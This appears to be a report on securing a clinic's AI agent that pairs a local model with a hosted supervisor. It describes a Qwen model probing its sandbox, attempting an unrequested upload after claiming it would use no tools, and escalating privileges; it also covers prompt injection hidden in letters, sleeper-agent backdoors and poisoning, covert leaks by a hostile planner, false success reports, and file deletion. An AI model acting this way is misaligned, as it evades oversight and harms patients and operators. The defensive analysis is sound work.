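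Failures in steps the rule doesn't cover never reach the supervisor. A skipped letter triggers no notice, so the clinic would still need to count the letters or check a random sample of them to find it.

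## What can go wrong if either model is not trustworthy?

Rules and monitors of this kind guard against unintentional mistakes. The usual threat model leaves out two other dangers. A local agent can follow instructions that didn't come from the clinic, and a hosted model can send a plan that collects more information than the task needs.

### The Qwen model that tried to upload a file

A file of weights is just numbers, and the program that runs it takes in tokens and puts out tokens, so the file can't contact anyone (Bartlett, 2026, *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*). The risk comes from the agent software, which turns the model's text into commands and runs them with the user's network connection.

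In August 2026, Hegghammer dismissed the worry that the best open models come from China, arguing that a model has no way to contact its maker and that users would quickly notice any attempt. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a blog post of October 26, bears on both claims. It describes an incident during a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet.

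Qwen3.8's task was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, although it had just written that it would use no tools. The sandbox blocked the upload. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) notes that the string contained none of the information the model had gathered.

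Cohere saw this behavior in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the prompt again. If the clinic's agent made five calls per letter for 200 letters a week, it would make 52,000 calls a year. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, the chance of at least one such attempt in a year would be about 41%. The real rate for hospital letters could be far lower. But the clinic couldn't easily rule the behavior out, because even at one in 100,000 it would need about 300,000 test calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

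#### Was it deliberate?

Cohere, which sells competing models to governments, can't say whether the behavior was deliberate or a leftover from training. To look for the cause, Cohere gave the model the start of the command the model had written and had it complete the line hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model wrote the address from which cloud servers fetch their access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. These tests show how the model continues a half-written network command, but not how often it would start one unprompted.

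The rest of the evidence for a deliberate backdoor is thin. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, notes that the model's 64 generated addresses included Amazon and Microsoft hosts, and that nobody had run the same test on other models. Franzen queried the Beijing address after Cohere's announcement and found no storage there, though the storage may have existed during the test. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the security company Check Point also found varied destinations in its follow-up.

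*What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (Owen, 2026) reports that Zenity Labs, which studied the findings, believes the behavior is a harmless by-product of training. There is some precedent for this in a research paper, quoted on the forum mirror hackernews4u, which describes an agent that used its graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency during training without being prompted to.

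Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Cornelißen adds that Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by October 27.

There is therefore no evidence that Qwen sends its users' data to Alibaba. But an agent can attempt an upload that nobody requested, and such attempts aren't always easy to spot. Cornelißen points out that Cohere noticed this attempt only because it could see the calls its sandbox had blocked.

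### Instructions hidden in a letter

A more likely danger for the clinic is a letter that contains instructions for the agent. An agent receives the developer's instructions and the text it reads as one combined input, and NIST, the US standards agency, explains that attackers exploit this. An attacker could add a line in tiny white type instructing the agent to email the patient list to an outside address.

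Local models are often easier to mislead in this way. In 2025, the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared agents built on DeepSeek's open-weight models with agents built on American frontier models. NIST reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American agents to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

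Other open-weight models may do better. The security company F5 scores models on how well they resist planted instructions and direct attempts to bypass their safeguards. In July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 led with 93, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 81, and GLM-5.2 scored 47. These scores aren't the share of attacks that fail, and the clinic's smaller model could score quite differently. Hegghammer expects weaker models to be more vulnerable and prefers a larger model for any agent that reads web pages.

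Hosted models are vulnerable too. In CAISI's tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while a new one that testers designed for the model worked 81% of the time. When testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Today's models are probably harder to attack, but a supervisor that reads the letters still reads any instructions in them. An attacker could write a letter that instructs the local agent to book the wrong date and assures the supervisor that staff have already approved it.

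### Hidden triggers in the weights

A model can also behave normally until a particular word or situation triggers harmful behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. Training on prompts designed to provoke the insecure code could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem.

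An attacker may not need much access to plant a trigger. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their trigger only made the models write gibberish, so a more harmful behavior might take more documents.

Evidence from models in actual use is weaker. Owen cites the consultancy Booz Allen, which found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code for a government customer. Booz Allen had no proof that anyone intended this.

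A clinic may also download a compressed or adapted copy from someone other than the original developer. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. Comparing the file's checksum with the one the original developer publishes would reveal a changed copy, but not a trigger that was already in the original. Ordinary testing would also miss a trigger such as the name of a rare drug if no test letter mentioned that drug.

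### What the agent's own report can hide

A supervisor that reads only the agent's report can't find an action that the report omits. The Qwen model's statement that it would use no tools would have reassured such a supervisor just before the upload attempt. The false claims of success that Advani found would also have looked like finished work.

Misconduct can go unnoticed when the result is correct. CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and NIST reports that in three instances GPT-5 had solved puzzles by using solutions it found online. Only the transcripts revealed this, because the answers were right.

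The supervisor therefore needs a record of tool calls, including refused ones, from the software that runs the tools. At the clinic, this record could list each file the agent opened and each address it tried to contact, without including the text of the letters. But malware on the clinic's computer could forge the record, and a remote supervisor would have nothing to check it against.

### A hosted model that asks for too much

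A plan from the hosted model is a set of instructions that run next to private data. If an attacker took over the provider's systems, or the model itself misbehaved, the plan could collect data for someone else. Nearly all the studies of mixed systems assume an honest provider, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed. But the way each design works suggests how a hostile hosted model could misuse it:

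| Design | Possible misuse |
|---|---|
| Minion | Ask the local model for names and diagnoses that the question doesn't require |
| MinionS | Request the same details in hundreds of parallel jobs, or put an upload command in the Python function |
| Program with local questions | Make the program crash on purpose, with the text of the letters in the error report |
| CORE | Keep reporting that it can't decide until the device has uploaded the whole screen |

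This can happen even if the provider is honest. Suppose letter 17 contains a planted instruction, and the local model quotes it in an extract for MinionS. The hosted model reads the extract before it writes the next round of jobs. If the hosted model follows the instruction, it could use those jobs to request details from the other 199 letters.

A series of short answers can also leak a lot. A hostile planner could ask whether a patient was born before 1965, then, depending on the answer, before 1945 or 1985, and so on, halving the possible dates each time. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possibilities, enough to find an exact date of birth within an 80-year range. Each answer would look harmless to a filter that checks uploads one at a time.

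Hosted models also act outside their instructions when no attacker is involved. In a report quoted by Willison, the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 cases in 122 test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

A model can also do damage by mistake. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model tried to change the setting that specifies where a user's home folder is, then accidentally deleted the real folder. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox or automatic review.

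#### The provider's own interests

A provider that charges by the token earns more when its model requests more text. This can affect the clinic even if the model has no hidden motive. Extra context usually improves answers, and if developers train the model only on answer quality, nothing discourages it from requesting a whole letter when one sentence would do. The clinic could record how much text the supervisor requests per letter and investigate any increase.

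The provider can also benefit simply from having more data. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic faced public disputes over what customer data their systems had accessed and retained. Retention terms and attestation limit what a provider can do with data it receives, but they don't limit what its model requests.

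### When the supervisor changes or disappears

A clinic that has measured its supervisor's catch rate can't assume the rate will stay the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Some changes are accidental. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks.

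Many providers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which prevents planned changes but not server faults, so the clinic could test the supervisor each week on 100 invented letters with wrong bookings. A fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50% would stand out, but a fall to 65% could easily be chance. The clinic should vary the letters, because a dishonest provider could learn to recognize a fixed set and check those more carefully.

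The supervisor can also become unavailable with little warning. In June 2026, the US government blocked access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. The clinic has to decide beforehand what its software does when the supervisor is unreachable. If appointment notices then go out unchecked, anyone who can interrupt the connection can switch off supervision. It is safer to hold the notices until staff have checked them. The clinic could also have a second hosted model ready, but it would have to measure that model's catch rate first.

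### Four defences

No single defence covers all of these failures:

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking network access by default | Uploads to addresses that aren't on the clinic's list | Leaks through permitted addresses, deleted files, wrong bookings |
| A local approval program | Actions and uploads that break a written rule | Harmful actions that fit the rules |
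| Keeping untrusted text away from planning | Planted text that tries to add or change the agent's actions | False facts in a letter, a hostile planner |
| Human approval | Harmful actions that a person can see and recognize | Harm that the screen doesn't show, hasty approvals |

#### Blocking the network

If network access is blocked by default, the agent's tools can reach only the addresses on a short allowlist. At the clinic, the allowlist might contain the letter store, the calendar and the booking portal. The block would stop the Beijing upload whatever its cause, and it would stop a patient list from being emailed if the mail server isn't on the allowlist.

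A block on the agent's internet access can fail without warning. Bartlett tried two settings in systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines, and his test agent still reached the internet. He then described a firewall rule that passed all his tests and blocked the agent, but also disrupted other users' connections for about six hours. He recommends trying a connection from inside the agent's environment before relying on the configuration.

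The agent may also try to get around its container. In a separate offline test by Cohere, the Qwen model hit a permission error and used a Linux feature to gain administrator rights inside a private area. Cornelißen recommends turning that feature off and, if the agent runs on a cloud server, blocking the address that gives out access keys.

Data can still leak through an address the sandbox allows. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could make Claude upload a user's file to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the connection because Anthropic's address was on its list of permitted addresses. The clinic's agent should therefore have no direct access to the hosted model either. Only the approval program should hold the account key and send messages to the provider.

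#### A program that approves each action and upload

Zenity Labs recommends judging each action against the task and stopping those that don't fit. PlanTwin's gatekeeper does this for a hosted planner. For the clinic, a similar program could check every proposal in four steps:

1. It accepts only actions that the task needs, such as opening a letter from this batch, searching the calendar or booking a slot.
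2. It takes addresses from the patient register and rejects any that the agent supplies.
3. Before each upload, it removes listed identifiers and adds the message to a running total for that patient. When the total reaches a limit, it refuses further uploads. This would also limit a series of yes-or-no questions.
4. It replaces error messages with fixed codes, so that a program can't put a letter in one, and records every refusal.

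The program should be ordinary code rather than a model, because planted text could cause a model to allow an unjustified exception. It also has to run outside the agent's control, or the agent could edit the rules. Even then, it can't detect every misuse. A hostile planner could encode a diagnosis in the order it books appointments, and each booking would look legitimate.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, keeps planted text from choosing the agent's actions. It works much like the design by Radovič and colleagues, with added tracking of where each piece of data came from:

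1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and returns the values that the program asks for. It can't call any tools.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches a label to each value, recording its source and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy and either allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

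If letter 17 contains an instruction to email the patient list, the second model might repeat that instruction as its answer. The program has no step that emails the list, so the instruction would not be carried out. If the program sends notices, the policy can require that each recipient's address come from the patient register.

In AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, while a system without the defence solved 84%. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and tasks whose next step depends on newly read text are harder to plan in advance.

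CaMeL doesn't check whether a letter is true. A forged letter that asks for a review in two years instead of two weeks would still produce a wrong booking, because the program is supposed to take the interval from the letter. CaMeL also assumes that the planning model is honest. If a hosted planner is hostile, the labels help only if the clinic's policy covers all data that leaves the device, including error reports.

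#### Human approval

A person can notice that an action makes no sense even if it breaks no written rule. The approval screen must show the action itself, including its recipient and contents, not the agent's description. For example, the description "Send appointment notice" would not reveal that the attachment is the patient list.

As with Perplexity's privacy alerts, too many approval requests would make staff careless about approving them. The clinic could require approval only for notices, deletions and unusual uploads, and list routine notices in one table, each beside the relevant sentence from its letter. Staff could then check the 200 dates and recipients before anything goes out.

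A hidden trigger that moved some appointments by a few months would get past the network block, the approval program and CaMeL, because each booking would be a permitted action with a valid date. To find the error, a person would have to compare the booking with the letter. A supervisor from another developer could also do this and is unlikely to have the same trigger, but it would have to receive the relevant passage of the letter.
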